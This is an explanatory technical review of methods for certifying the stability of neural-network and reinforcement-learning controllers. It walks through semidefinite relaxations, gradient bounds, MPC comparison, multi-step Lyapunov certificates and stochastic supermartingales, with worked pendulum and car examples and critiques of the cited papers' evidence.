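Yin and colleagues apply this idea to a whole network that controls a linear system. They stack the inputs and outputs of all the neurons into two long vectors, which leaves only linear operations between them. The certificate is V(x) = xᵀPx, with the goal at 0, and the calculation has five steps:

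1. Choose a limit for the inputs of the first layer.
2. Work out the resulting range of every neuron in the later layers by interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst cases of the layer before.
3. Compute the sector of each neuron from its range.
4. Look for a positive definite matrix P and non-negative weights λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

   V(x_next) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(vᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

   for all nonzero combinations of the state x and the neuron outputs w.
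5. Require that the ellipse V(x) ≤ 1 lie inside the set of states that respect the limit from the first step.

For the real network, every term of the sum is non-negative, so the inequality can hold only if V falls. The last requirement keeps the argument from being circular, because a trajectory that starts in the ellipse stays there, which keeps the neuron inputs within their limits and the sectors valid.

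The inequality is quadratic in x and w, so it is equivalent to a certain symmetric matrix being negative definite. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on P and the weights λᵢ, so finding P and the weights is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle reliably. Yin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest sum of diagonal entries of P, which tends to make the ellipse large. They suggest repeating the calculation for a range of first-layer limits and keeping the largest ellipse.

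This process is more conservative for a network than for a single neuron. Suppose 32 first-layer outputs can each reach 0.1 and feed a second-layer neuron through weights of average size 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives this neuron an input range of 1.6 and a lower slope of 0.58, although few real states, if any, would push all 32 outputs in the worst direction at once.

The program also treats the neurons as independent. Consider a controller built from two ReLU neurons,

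u = −[ReLU(0.7x) − ReLU(−0.7x)].

This equals −0.7x exactly, so without clipping the example becomes x_next = 0.5x, which is stable everywhere. But a ReLU outputs either zero or its input, so its sector around 0 runs from slope 0 to slope 1, however narrow the range. The relaxation therefore allows both neurons to output zero at once, which would mean no control, and the semidefinite program has no solution for any region. Tanh neurons avoid this problem near the goal because their sectors narrow toward a single slope as the range shrinks.

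Newer work still uses such relaxations. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) presents a method for designing controllers, with conditions that are somewhat conservative but can be written as linear matrix inequalities, the constraints of a semidefinite program. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) instead verifies stability with sum-of-squares programming.

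### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues trained both controllers with policy gradient methods, which are reinforcement-learning methods that adjust the policy along an estimated gradient of the expected reward. Each network has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. During training, the policy chose actions at random around the network's output, but afterwards the controller used the output directly.

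The pendulum controller had all its constant terms (biases) fixed at zero during training. A tanh network without biases outputs zero at the goal, so the offset problem cannot arise. This training choice removed one obstacle to certifying the controller afterward.

A pendulum is not linear, so they treated the difference between the angle and its sine as another uncertain element with its own sector. They assumed the angle stays within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) of upright, where this difference is at most 8.7 per cent of the angle. They also used a sector for the torque limit of 0.7 newton metres, as in the example above. They set the input limit for the first layer at 0.1.

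The program found an ellipse that satisfies all these assumptions. Yin and colleagues plot it with simulated trajectories but give neither its area nor a ratio. The true region could be considerably larger. Gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 newton metres on this pendulum, so the motor can hold it at any lean up to about 72 degrees, and a controller that used the full torque could bring it back from rest at any smaller angle. The trained policy may not do this, but the proof couldn't have covered angles beyond 42 degrees anyway, because the analysis stopped there.

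With the first-layer limit set to 0.1, each neuron in that layer produces at least 99.7 per cent of what a linear unit would, so the certified region contains only states where the layer is practically linear.

The four state variables in the car example are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error, and their rates of change. The car drives at 28 metres per second, and its steering angle cannot exceed 30 degrees. The policy was trained on randomly curved roads, but the proof is for a straight road. The proof also covers an imperfect actuator, whose unknown linear dynamics may distort the steering signal by up to 10 per cent.

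Here Yin and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. The first used sectors alone. A sector limits each time step separately, so the relaxed neuron may jump from the lower line to the upper one between steps, even if its input hardly changes. A real tanh neuron cannot do this, because its slope always lies between some minimum m and 1. The second description adds a constraint that links consecutive steps, known as the off-by-one constraint:

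Σₖ (wₖ − m vₖ) [(vₖ − wₖ) − (vₖ₋₁ − wₖ₋₁)] ≥ 0,

where k counts the time steps and the sum may stop at any of them.

With the first-layer limit at 0.6 in both cases, the determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶, where P is the part of the matrix that corresponds to the car's own state. The volume of an ellipsoid grows with the square root of this determinant, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4 times as it would be if volume were proportional to the determinant, as Yin and colleagues describe it. This is an average gain of 17 per cent in each of the four directions for the same controller.

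The extra constraint enlarges the program by adding a variable for each of the 64 neurons to carry information from the previous step. The Lyapunov function then depends on 68 variables instead of 4, and its matrix has 2,346 free entries instead of 10. There is no simulated region of attraction for the car to compare with either ellipsoid.

### Bounds on the policy's gradient

Yin and colleagues' method requires every weight of the network. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) instead uses only known bounds on the policy's partial derivatives, which measure how fast each output changes with each state variable. A single semidefinite program certifies every policy whose derivatives stay within these bounds, whatever the size of the network. Jin and Lavaei reason that a stable controller in the real world should be smooth, so a small change in the state should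 cause only a small change in the action.

Separate bounds for each input-output pair are tighter than one overall Lipschitz constant. Jin and Lavaei illustrate this with a function whose two outputs are tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, with |a| ≤ 0.1, and sin(x₂). Its overall constant is 1. The separate bounds also show that the first output does not depend on x₂ and has a slope between −0.1 and 0.6 in x₁. Outputs that depend on only some of the inputs are common in decentralised control, where each controller measures only part of the system.

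The proof does not yield a region of attraction. It shows that the loop has a finite L₂ gain γ, which means

∫ |y|² dt ≤ γ² ∫ |e|² dt,

where y is the measured state and e is a disturbance added to the control, such as the random exploration during training. A disturbance of limited total energy then causes a response of limited total energy. The method also assumes that the linear part of the system is stable without the policy. For an unstable system, an engineer first has to add a stabilising controller, and reinforcement learning then improves the performance. In the flight-formation example, a fixed feedback rule keeps each aircraft internally stable, and the learned policy supplies an additional input.

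Gradient bounds can certify a much smaller region than sector bounds. In the clipped example, the policy's slope is −0.7 near the goal and 0 wherever the motor is at its limit. A slope of 0 does not offset the factor 1.2, so gradient bounds can prove stability only up to |x| = 1/7, where clipping begins. The sector proof reaches |x| = 0.5 because it depends on the size of the control relative to the distance from the goal, not on how the control changes between nearby states.

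Jin and Lavaei propose enforcing the bounds during training. Their training objective penalises abrupt changes in the action and large policy gradients. They also add a hard limit. If the network's Lipschitz constant l exceeds the certified value l°, the training program multiplies the weights of each of the n layers by (l°/l)^(1/n). For example, if a three-layer network has a constant of 8 and the certified value is 1, the program halves the weights of every layer.

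They applied this to flight formation and to frequency control in a power grid. They reported that policies within the certified bounds performed well and that learning remained stable. Like the results from joint training, these results provide no evidence about ordinary policies.

### Comparison with a known stabilising controller

Schwan and colleagues start from model predictive control (MPC), which computes the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective over the next N steps, applies the first input and repeats the calculation at the next state. For a linear system with suitable constraints, MPC has a stability proof, and its optimal objective value J* is a Lyapunov function. The calculation can be too slow for cheap hardware, so engineers train a faster network to imitate MPC, but this network has no stability proof of its own.

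One remedy is to measure the largest difference between the two controllers. Schwan and colleagues encode the ReLU network and the MPC problem together as a mixed-integer program and compute this difference exactly. If the MPC tolerates input disturbances of at least that size, the network also keeps the system under control.

The earlier example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose the clipped controller is the reference and a network differs from it by up to 0.05. The proof has to allow for the worst error at every state. Beyond |x| = 0.25, such an error could push the state outwards, so the certified region is half the true one. Near the goal, the same error could keep the state anywhere within |x| ≤ 0.1. Schwan and colleagues solve the problem near the goal by switching to a linear controller there, so the certified controller isn't purely the network.

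They tested the method on a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and one input between 0 and 1. The reference controller was an MPC designed to withstand input disturbances of up to 0.1. They trained a network with two layers of 50 ReLU neurons on 5,000 of the MPC's decisions. Its output differed from the MPC's by at most 0.073, which is below the 0.1 limit, so the proof covers every state at which the MPC has a solution. This is the most complete coverage in any of these studies, although designing an MPC for disturbances reduces the set of states it can handle. To enlarge that set again, they doubled the MPC's horizon N from 10 to 20.

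Schwan and colleagues' other test checks directly whether J* decreases when the network controls the system. This is hard because J* at the next state is itself the result of an optimisation. They replace this inner problem with its optimality conditions, using a binary variable for each constraint to record whether it is active. A solver then searches all states for the one where J* decreases least.

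For the converter, they ran this test on a different network, which had a small optimisation problem as one of its layers. Its output differed from that of an ordinary MPC by up to 0.24, almost a quarter of the input range. It still passed, because a large deviation is harmless as long as J* keeps falling. On a real converter, this controller brought the voltage to its target in 2.33 milliseconds.

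Schwan and colleagues had less success turning this decrease into a certified region. They look for a ball around the goal in which the MPC problem remains solvable after the network's first input, then take the largest suitable sublevel set of J* inside it. The ball's radius depends on a Lipschitz constant, and they call the resulting region "very conservative". The true region lies between this one and an outer bound they also compute, which is smaller than the set of states the MPC can handle.

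The method needs a linear system and a reference controller, and Schwan and colleagues tested it only on controllers trained to imitate MPC. A reinforcement-learned policy may be stable but act quite differently from any MPC. It would then fail the comparison of outputs, though it might pass the direct test.

In the tests by Schwan and colleagues, solving time rose exponentially with the number of neurons. Unlike the time needed for checks on a grid, it does not depend directly on the number of state variables. Mixed-integer verifiers are also used in joint training, where *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) calls scalability the biggest challenge.

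### Telling a weak relaxation from a bad policy

A semidefinite program may have no solution because of the relaxation or because of the policy. In the car example, the program with sector constraints alone had a solution only for first-layer limits up to 0.67. With the same controller and the off-by-one constraint added, it had a solution up to 1.4, so the relaxation caused the failures between these values. Above 1.4 the cause is unknown, because a tighter relaxation might still give a solution.

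Jin and Lavaei analyse the cause mathematically for linear systems. Their program in effect replaces the policy with a larger family of policies, in which each output is a sum of one term per state variable and each term can vary freely within its bounds. They prove that the program has a solution whenever every member of this family keeps the system stable. If the program has no solution, some member destabilises the system, but that member need not be the trained policy.

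Schwan and colleagues compared their direct test with an earlier one by Fabiani and Goulart, which relies on the size of the approximation error and its Lipschitz constant. The system was a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line), and the networks imitated an MPC. To prove convergence to the goal, the earlier test needed an error below 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. None of the networks had an error that small, and the errors' Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too large. The direct test still proved convergence for most of the networks, including some very small ones, which shows that the earlier test's conditions were too strict in those cases.

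The direct test failed for networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. Schwan and colleagues attribute this to chance in training and expect that more careful training would produce networks that pass. That is plausible, since even smaller networks passed. But the test uses only one candidate, J*, and they show no simulations of the networks that failed, so some may still be stable.

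## Does allowing temporary increases make learned policies certifiable?

A pendulum with a weak motor must first swing away from the upright position to gather enough speed to reach it, but an ordinary Lyapunov function must decrease throughout. Long and colleagues relaxed this requirement by letting their certificate increase for several steps if a weighted average of its later values is lower than its present value. They build the certificate from the value function, which reinforcement learning often produces along with the policy.

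They tried this on five pretrained policies, three for a pendulum and two for a cart that balances a pole, and found no violation at any state they sampled. None of these five results is a proof. The paper's proofs are for other, smaller controllers, which they trained together with the certificates.

### The discount example

The idea grew out of a system with one state variable, x_next = 2x + u, with cost x² + u² per step. Long and colleagues took it from Postoyan, Buşoniu and colleagues (2017), *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. As noted earlier, the optimal controller stabilises this system exactly when the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. To see why, write the total discounted cost as J(x) = px² and choose u to minimise x² + u² + γp(2x + u)². With q = γp, the closed loop becomes

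x_next = 2x / (1 + q), where q² + (1 − 5γ)q − γ = 0.

The state shrinks if q is above 1, and q = 1 corresponds to γ = 1/3.

With several state variables, the controller depends on γ in a more complicated way. Postoyan and colleagues therefore derived a test that doesn't require computing the controller for each γ. The test adds a quadratic residual to J and uses matrix inequalities to find a threshold above which every discount factor gives a stable loop. In this example, the threshold is 0.809, far above the true value of 1/3.

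| Discount factor γ | One step multiplies x by | One step multiplies x² by | Does x² fall? | Does the loop pass the one-step test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.91 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.28 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.18 | Yes | Yes |

x² decreases whenever the loop is stable, so a classical certificate exists for every γ above 1/3. The value function J(x) = px² is a multiple of x², so it is already a Lyapunov function here and needs no residual. The gap between 1/3 and 0.809 therefore measures how coarse the test is.

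The coarseness comes from the bounds used in the test. Recall that J changes over one step by [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ]/γ, where ℓ is the cost of that step. The test replaces J by the undiscounted cost, 4.236x², which is larger. It also replaces ℓ/γ by a smaller quantity, which is at best x² in this example. The change in J is then at most

[4.236(1 − γ)/γ − 1] x²,

and this bound is negative only for γ above 0.809. At γ = 0.5, it would permit J to rise by 3.24x², although J really falls by 1.72x².

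Long and colleagues report that a two-step version of the test lowers the threshold to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. The two-step figure is hard to confirm because one inequality in the preprint has a minus sign that leaves one matrix without an upper limit. As printed, the test would also pass loops with γ well below 1/3, which are unstable.

Even if the reported threshold is right, this example doesn't show that a certificate needs to rise temporarily, because x² never rises when the loop is stable. If γ is below 1/3, x² rises at every step, so averaging over several steps cannot produce a decrease.

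### The multi-step condition

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_M be the next M states of the closed loop after x. A multi-step certificate V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it satisfies

(1/M) [σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x) for every x other than the goal.

The weights σᵢ(x) are non-negative, have an average of at least 1, and may differ from state to state. With M = 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

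When the weights can depend on the state, the condition holds exactly when at least one of the next M states has a lower V than x. If all M states had values of V(x) or more, their weighted average would also be at least V(x), so the condition could not hold. If V(xⱼ) is below V(x) for some j, we can set σⱼ = M and all the other weights to zero. The weighted average is then V(xⱼ), and the condition holds.

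To see what this freedom offers, consider a stable linear loop with two state variables, a and b:

a_next = 0.5a + 2b, b_next = 0.5b.

Starting from a = 0, b = 1, the squared distance from the goal, a² + b², rises from 1 to 4.25, then falls to 4.06, 2.27 and 1.004, and drops below its starting value only at the fifth step, when it reaches 0.39. The increase at the first step rules it out as a classical Lyapunov function, but it works as a multi-step certificate with M = 5 because five steps bring every starting state closer to the goal.

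The function a² + 10b² is a classical certificate for this example too. It falls at every step because it gives more weight to b, whose decay eventually brings a down as well. The multi-step condition saves the effort of finding the right shape for V here, but it doesn't prove the stability of any loop that a classical function couldn't.

### Turning a multi-step certificate into a classical one

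The same is true more generally. For constant weights and M = 2, the condition is

(σ₁/2)V(x_{k+1}) + (σ₂/2)V(x_{k+2}) < V(x_k), with σ₁ + σ₂ ≥ 2.

Define a new function that also includes the next value of V:

W(x_k) = V(x_k) + (σ₂/2)V(x_{k+1}).

Over one step, W changes by

W(x_{k+1}) − W(x_k) = (1 − σ₂/2)V(x_{k+1}) + (σ₂/2)V(x_{k+2}) − V(x_k).

Since 1 − σ₂/2 is at most σ₁/2, the right-hand side is no larger than the weighted average minus V(x_k), which is negative. So W falls at every step. Because W is also zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, it is a classical Lyapunov function.

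Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and V takes the values 1, 2 and 0.7 on three consecutive states. The weighted average of the last two values is (0.4 × 2 + 1.6 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.96. This is below the initial value of 1, so the condition holds even though V doubles on the first step. W falls from 2.6 to 2.56 on that step.

The preprint's appendix proposes a different sum, V(x_k) + βV(x_{k+1}) with a small β, but the argument for it omits a positive term. With β = 0.1, a value the appendix allows for these weights, the sum rises from 1.2 to 2.07 in the same example.

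Long and colleagues leave open how to write a classical function explicitly when some weights may be zero. A formula does exist if V always falls by a fixed percentage within M steps. Take 2 per cent, the rate they use in training, and choose a number μ slightly above 1 such that μ^(M−1) is below 1/0.98. Then define

U(x) = the smallest of V(x), μV(x₁), μ²V(x₂), …, μ^(M−1)V(x_{M−1}).

If the smallest term belongs to a later state, that state is one step closer after the system moves, so its factor is divided by μ and U falls. If the smallest term is V(x) itself, one of the next M states has a value of at most 0.98V(x). One step later, that state's factor is at most μ^(M−1), so U falls below V(x). The only exception is a loop that can land exactly on the goal in fewer than M steps, because U would then be zero at states other than the goal.

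Under a multi-step certificate, a trajectory that starts in the sublevel set V(x) ≤ ρ may leave it and return later, which a classical certificate would rule out. With the weights 0.4 and 1.6, V can grow almost fivefold in one step. The proof must therefore show that the intermediate states stay within the domain where the verifier checked the condition. If they do, the sublevel set is still part of the region of attraction, but an engineer can't assume that the system will stay inside it.

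### Why a value function may rise along a good trajectory

The multi-step condition is more convincingly useful for trained policies on nonlinear systems. Suppose a pendulum leans slightly too far for its motor to hold, so it is about to fall and swing all the way round. The current step has a cost of only 0.1 because the pendulum is still almost upright, but the total discounted cost from this state, J, is 200. With γ = 0.99, J falls only where the current cost exceeds (1 − 0.99) × 200 = 2. Here J rises by about 1.9 in one step, even though the policy does what it should, because the high-cost part of the swing is now one step closer and is discounted less.

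Without discounting, J would fall by 0.1. The discount factor causes the rise, which ends once the pendulum reaches the high-cost part of its path. A condition that covers several future steps can allow such a rise if J falls soon enough afterward.

A trained value function also contains approximation errors, and it is rarely exactly zero at the goal. Long and colleagues correct for both with the candidate

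V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖².

Here φ is the learned residual, a neural network. Subtracting the values at the goal makes V zero there, and the last term keeps it positive everywhere else. A second network computes the M weights for each state, and its output layer scales them so their average is 1. Both networks have three layers of width 64.

To train them, Long and colleagues simulate M steps of the closed loop from many randomly chosen states. They then adjust both networks by gradient descent to reduce

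F(x) = (1/M) [σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] − 0.98V(x)

wherever it is positive. The aim is for the weighted average to end up at least 2 per cent below the present value. The policy and its value function J stay fixed throughout, so this is post-hoc certification in the strict sense. It requires simulated trajectories but not the system's equations. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cartpole on one workstation.

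### Five policies and no violation found

The pendulum is the swing-up task from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. The angle can take any value and the speed ranges from −8 to 8. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. Long and colleagues trained certificates for policies from PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned model.

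In the cartpole task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a cart must swing up a pole and balance it while returning to the centre of its track. Certificates were trained for a SAC policy and a TD-MPC policy. All policies explored at random during training, but for the test they always took their most likely action, so the closed loop was deterministic.

| Benchmark | Policies | Steps M | States tested | Violations found | Radius of the excluded ball |
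|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cartpole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the SAC policy on the pendulum, they also plot V along several trajectories, where it goes up and down but declines overall. For the cartpole, they plot the condition on three two-dimensional slices of the state space and see no violation there either.

The pendulum result contrasts with that of Chang and Gao, who could not find any region for their PPO policy. It supports the suspicion that their choice of candidate explains the failure, but can't confirm it, because the two PPO policies are different networks and the conditions also differ.

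According to an online summary of the published version of the paper by Long and colleagues, the weight network gave the last fifth of the horizon 30 to 38 per cent of the total weight, compared with 20 per cent if all steps counted equally. This is consistent with a V that often rises at first and falls later, but it doesn't prove that allowing V to rise was necessary, because a network may shift its weights towards later steps even when V falls at each one. The results table for the fixed policies has no row for M = 1, so it doesn't show how often a one-step certificate fails for the same policies.

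Long and colleagues left out the PPO policy for the cartpole because it failed to stabilise the system from some initial states. This is reasonable, since no valid certificate could cover the full state space for such a policy, but it means the 100 per cent success rate applies only to policies that had already worked in simulation. Running the same training on the failed policy would have been a useful control. If the check had found violations there, the absence of violations for the other policies would be more convincing.

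### How much the samples can show

Long and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that their approach "successfully certifies the stability of RL policies". For the five fixed policies, the evidence is a sampled check, and we can calculate how strong it is. Suppose a share p of all states violates the condition. The chance that N independent random samples all miss them is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is compatible with zero failures at 95 per cent confidence:

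p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The bound is 0.03 per cent of the states for the pendulum and 0.0003 per cent for the cartpole. Both figures assume that the states were sampled uniformly and that each policy was tested on the full number of states.

Even such small shares can contain a patch large enough to matter. The pendulum's state space has an area of about 100 (2π in angle times 16 in speed), so 0.03 per cent corresponds to a disc with a radius of about 0.1, twice that of the excluded ball. The ball is so small that 10,000 random samples would have a 46 per cent chance of missing it completely.

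The cartpole test used a hundred times as many samples as the pendulum test, but the cartpole has four independent state variables instead of two. A box that fills three millionths of its state space can span 4.2 per cent of each variable's range. The corresponding figure for the pendulum is 1.7 per cent. The cartpole test is therefore weaker when measured by the width of the gap that might remain.

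We also know that violations exist for the pendulum if the policy balances it and the torque varies continuously with the pendulum's position all the way around the circle. When the pendulum is at rest and leans slightly to one side, the policy has to accelerate it toward the other. The acceleration of a resting pendulum therefore has opposite signs on the two sides of upright, so it must be zero at some angle on the path between them that passes through the lowest point.

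A pendulum placed at rest at that angle stays there. Every later state is the same as x, so the weighted average of V over those states equals V(x), which is not below 0.98V(x). The condition therefore fails at that state for every possible V and every horizon M, and for continuous V and weights it also fails in a small neighbourhood. This resting point is usually harmless because it is unstable, and the slightest push moves the pendulum away. Still, no continuous policy can satisfy the condition on the whole state space outside a small ball around the goal, even if its sampled success rate is 100 per cent.

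It is also unclear how much the sampled check adds to ordinary simulation. One could simulate the policy from 10,000 random states, and if the pendulum always settles, the same formula bounds the share of starting states from which it fails to settle within the simulated time. The certificate check follows each state for only 15 steps and relies on the condition to cover the rest of the trajectory, so the condition must hold wherever the trajectory goes. If 0.03 per cent of states violate it, the share of starting states affected could be much larger, because many trajectories may pass through the same small region.

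### What happens near the goal

In the experiments, Long and colleagues drop their assumption that the policy outputs zero at the goal, because trained policies often settle slightly away from it. They exclude a ball around the goal from both training and testing, so even a complete proof outside the ball would not establish what happens inside it.

For the pendulum, a radius of 0.05 corresponds to a lean of about 3 degrees at rest. The cartpole's excluded ball is ten times as wide. It includes states where the cart is centred and motionless but the pole leans about 29 degrees, and states where the pole is upright but the cart is half a unit from the centre. The check doesn't cover balancing the pole from such states, which is a large part of the task.

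### Proofs for jointly trained controllers

In a separate set of experiments, Long and colleagues do use a formal verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN. Here they train the controller and V together, starting from a joint-training method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. They replace its one-step decrease condition with the multi-step one and then try to prove, for every state x in a bounded domain, that

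either V(x) ≥ ρ, or F(x) ≤ 0 and all of x₁, …, x_M lie in the domain.

If this holds, every trajectory that starts with V(x) < ρ keeps returning to lower values of V and converges to the goal. These experiments use constant weights, chosen by grid search, because a trained weight network would make verification too hard.

The benchmarks are a pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, and a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The table gives the volume of the certified region, which Long and colleagues estimated from a million random points, averaged over ten trials.

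| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Growth from M = 1 to M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 109% |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 10% |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 10% |

The pendulum's region more than doubles, while the other two grow by a tenth. In six dimensions, a region with a tenth more volume extends only about 1.6 per cent further in each direction. The summary of the published version by Long and colleagues lists almost the same averages, along with their spread. For path tracking, the volume is 23.6 ± 0.5 for M = 2 and 23.9 ± 0.5 for M = 3, so the third step may have made no difference.

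Each column belongs to a newly trained controller, so the certificate may account for only part of the growth. The definition of the region changes as well. For M = 1, trajectories can't leave the certified region, but for M = 2 and M = 3 they can. Because the weights are constant, each verified certificate also has a classical counterpart. For the pendulum with M = 2 the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, which gives W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x₁). With M = 3 they are 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2, and an analogous calculation gives

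W(x) = V(x) + 0.9V(x₁) + 0.4V(x₂).

A classical certificate could therefore prove the same controllers stable, but it would have to contain one or two copies of the closed loop, which a small network or a quadratic function cannot easily approximate.

The verified pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the sampled tests. Its motor can produce 6 newton metres, about eight times the largest torque gravity exerts on it, so it can lift the pendulum from any position without first swinging it back and forth. The domain treats the angle as an ordinary number between −12 and 12 radians, almost two full turns each way, so an upright pendulum that has made a full turn is in a different state from an upright one that has not. This removes the obstacle of the second resting point, because the controller can unwind the turn instead of stopping at the nearest upright position.

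The networks are small, too. The pendulum and vehicle controllers each have four layers of width 8, and the quadrotor controller has two. The certificate is a neural network for the pendulum and a quadratic function for the other two systems.

Proofs also take longer with each additional step, because the verifier has to bound the controller and the dynamics at every step, and uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. According to the summary of Long and colleagues' work, verifying the pendulum took 11.7 seconds initially and 39.2 seconds with a longer horizon. Verifying the quadrotor with M = 3 took more than 5,600 seconds, or over an hour and a half.

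For the pretrained policies, the verifier would have to follow 15 or 20 steps. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying such a policy with its learned weights and certificate is still computationally challenging with existing tools. The verifier could leave out the weight network, since it is enough to show that V is at least 2 per cent lower at one of the next M states, but it would still have to deal with repeated evaluations of the policy. They also say they don't know how to find the shortest workable horizon for a given system and have not applied the method to high-dimensional systems such as humanoid robots or dexterous hands.

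## Can a fixed policy be certified to reach a goal region?

A pendulum on a shaking base never comes to rest, however good its controller, because each disturbance moves it again. For such a system, a proof can at best show that the state reaches a small region around the goal and then stays there or keeps returning. Proving that the state reaches a goal region also suits tasks where only arrival matters, such as docking a spacecraft.

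Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained two neural policies by reinforcement learning, froze them, and found a certificate for each (*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, 2021). Their proofs depend on an assumption about the goal region that their algorithm does not check and their benchmarks violate. In two later studies of spacecraft docking, the proofs apply only to controllers that the researchers had retrained or redesigned.

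### Ranking supermartingales

Suppose the next state also depends on a random disturbance ω, so that x_next = f(x, π(x), ω), and let T be the target set. A ranking supermartingale is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies, for some fixed ε > 0,

E[V(x_next)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside T.

Here E is the average over the possible disturbances, so a single disturbance may raise V as long as V falls on average. This condition does not apply inside T, and V need not be zero there. A policy that settles slightly away from the goal, as in the earlier offset example, is therefore not a problem if its resting point lies in T.

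V decreases by at least ε per step on average and cannot drop below zero, so the expected number of steps to reach T is at most V(x₀)/ε. The system therefore reaches T with probability 1, and the probability that it needs t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt).

Lechner and colleagues also derive a bound that shrinks exponentially with t, but their proof contains a slip. It uses c, a limit on how far the state moves in one step, as a limit on how much V changes. If V can change by up to L_V per unit of distance, the limit on the change in V should be L_V c.

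For example, the clipped controller from the first section gives the loop x_next = 0.5x up to |x| = 1/7 and x_next = 1.2x − 0.1 for larger positive x. Each step also adds a symmetric random disturbance of at most 0.01, and the target T is the interval |x| ≤ 0.04. Outside T, for states up to |x| = 0.4, V(x) = |x| falls by at least 0.02 per step on average. The expected time to reach T from x = 0.4 is therefore at most 0.4/0.02 = 20 steps. Without disturbances, it takes nine steps.

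To complete the proof, trajectories must stay in T once they reach it and must never leave the domain where V is known to fall. Both conditions hold, because a state in T moves to at most 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.03 and a state at 0.4 moves to at most 0.39.

### Checking an average at every state

Lechner and colleagues check the decrease on a grid with a safety margin, as Richards and colleagues did for systems without noise. With τ again the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, each grid point must satisfy

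E[V(x_next)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate V, the system f and the policy π. Moving the state by τ changes V(x) by at most L_V τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and the next value of V by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ.

The average on the left has no formula because V is a neural network, so the verifier computes an upper bound on it. It divides the range of disturbances into cells, computes an upper bound on V(x_next) for each cell by interval arithmetic, and adds up these bounds, each weighted by its cell's probability. Averaging over random samples would give only a statistical estimate. At 100 random states of the pendulum, the verifier's bound approached the average of 1,000 simulated steps as the cells became smaller.

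When a grid point fails the check, the program samples more next states from it and continues training V, while the policy stays fixed.

### Two frozen policies

Lechner and colleagues trained both policies with PPO, each with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and penalised large Lipschitz constants during training. The penalty makes verification easier because the policy's Lipschitz constant, L_π, enters the margin, so a policy that reacts sharply to small changes of state needs a finer grid. They do not report trying to verify a policy trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether an ordinary PPO policy would have passed.

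The two benchmarks are a pendulum and a linear system with a clipped input. Both have two state variables and random disturbances. The domain is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the target set is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2. For a pendulum at rest, these limits correspond to leans of 29 and 11 degrees. The certificate is a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units.

The program found and verified a certificate for each policy. The table compares its running time with and without a step that refines the grid only around the states that fail.

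| System | Without local refinement | With local refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 559 seconds | 3,007 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2,020 seconds | 176 seconds |

Both tasks are easy to control. According to the published equations, the motor can change the pendulum's speed by 8 in one step, while gravity changes it by at most 0.75. The linear system does not diverge even without a controller.

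The number of state variables limits the method more than the difficulty of the task does. For the linear system, the final grid had τ = 0.002, which requires at least 52,500 points. With four state variables and the same limits, the grid would require at least 3.8 billion points.

### Does the state stay in the target set?

Lechner and colleagues' theorem assumes that the goal region T is closed under the dynamics, so no disturbance can carry a state out of it. They call this realistic because systems tend to move slowly near their stable points. But the algorithm takes T as an input and doesn't check that it is closed.

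The paper's equations contradict this claim. A pendulum at rest at an angle of 0.2 from upright is on the edge of T. Each step first computes the new speed, then adds 0.05 times that speed to the angle. If the controller pushes the pendulum towards upright at a speed of −0.1, the angle falls only to 0.195. The absolute values of the angle and speed then add up to 0.295, so the state is outside T. The controller could avoid this only by keeping the speed at zero, but then the disturbances would carry the state across the edge about half the time. Whatever the controller does, the pendulum leaves T from this state with a probability of at least one half. The same is true of the linear system at the corresponding state.

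The calculation also applies to a pendulum at rest with a lean of 0.5, at the edge of the domain. The theorem assumes that trajectories never leave the domain, and nobody has checked that V falls outside it. A simulator that clips states back into the domain would remove this second problem, but the published equations don't include clipping.

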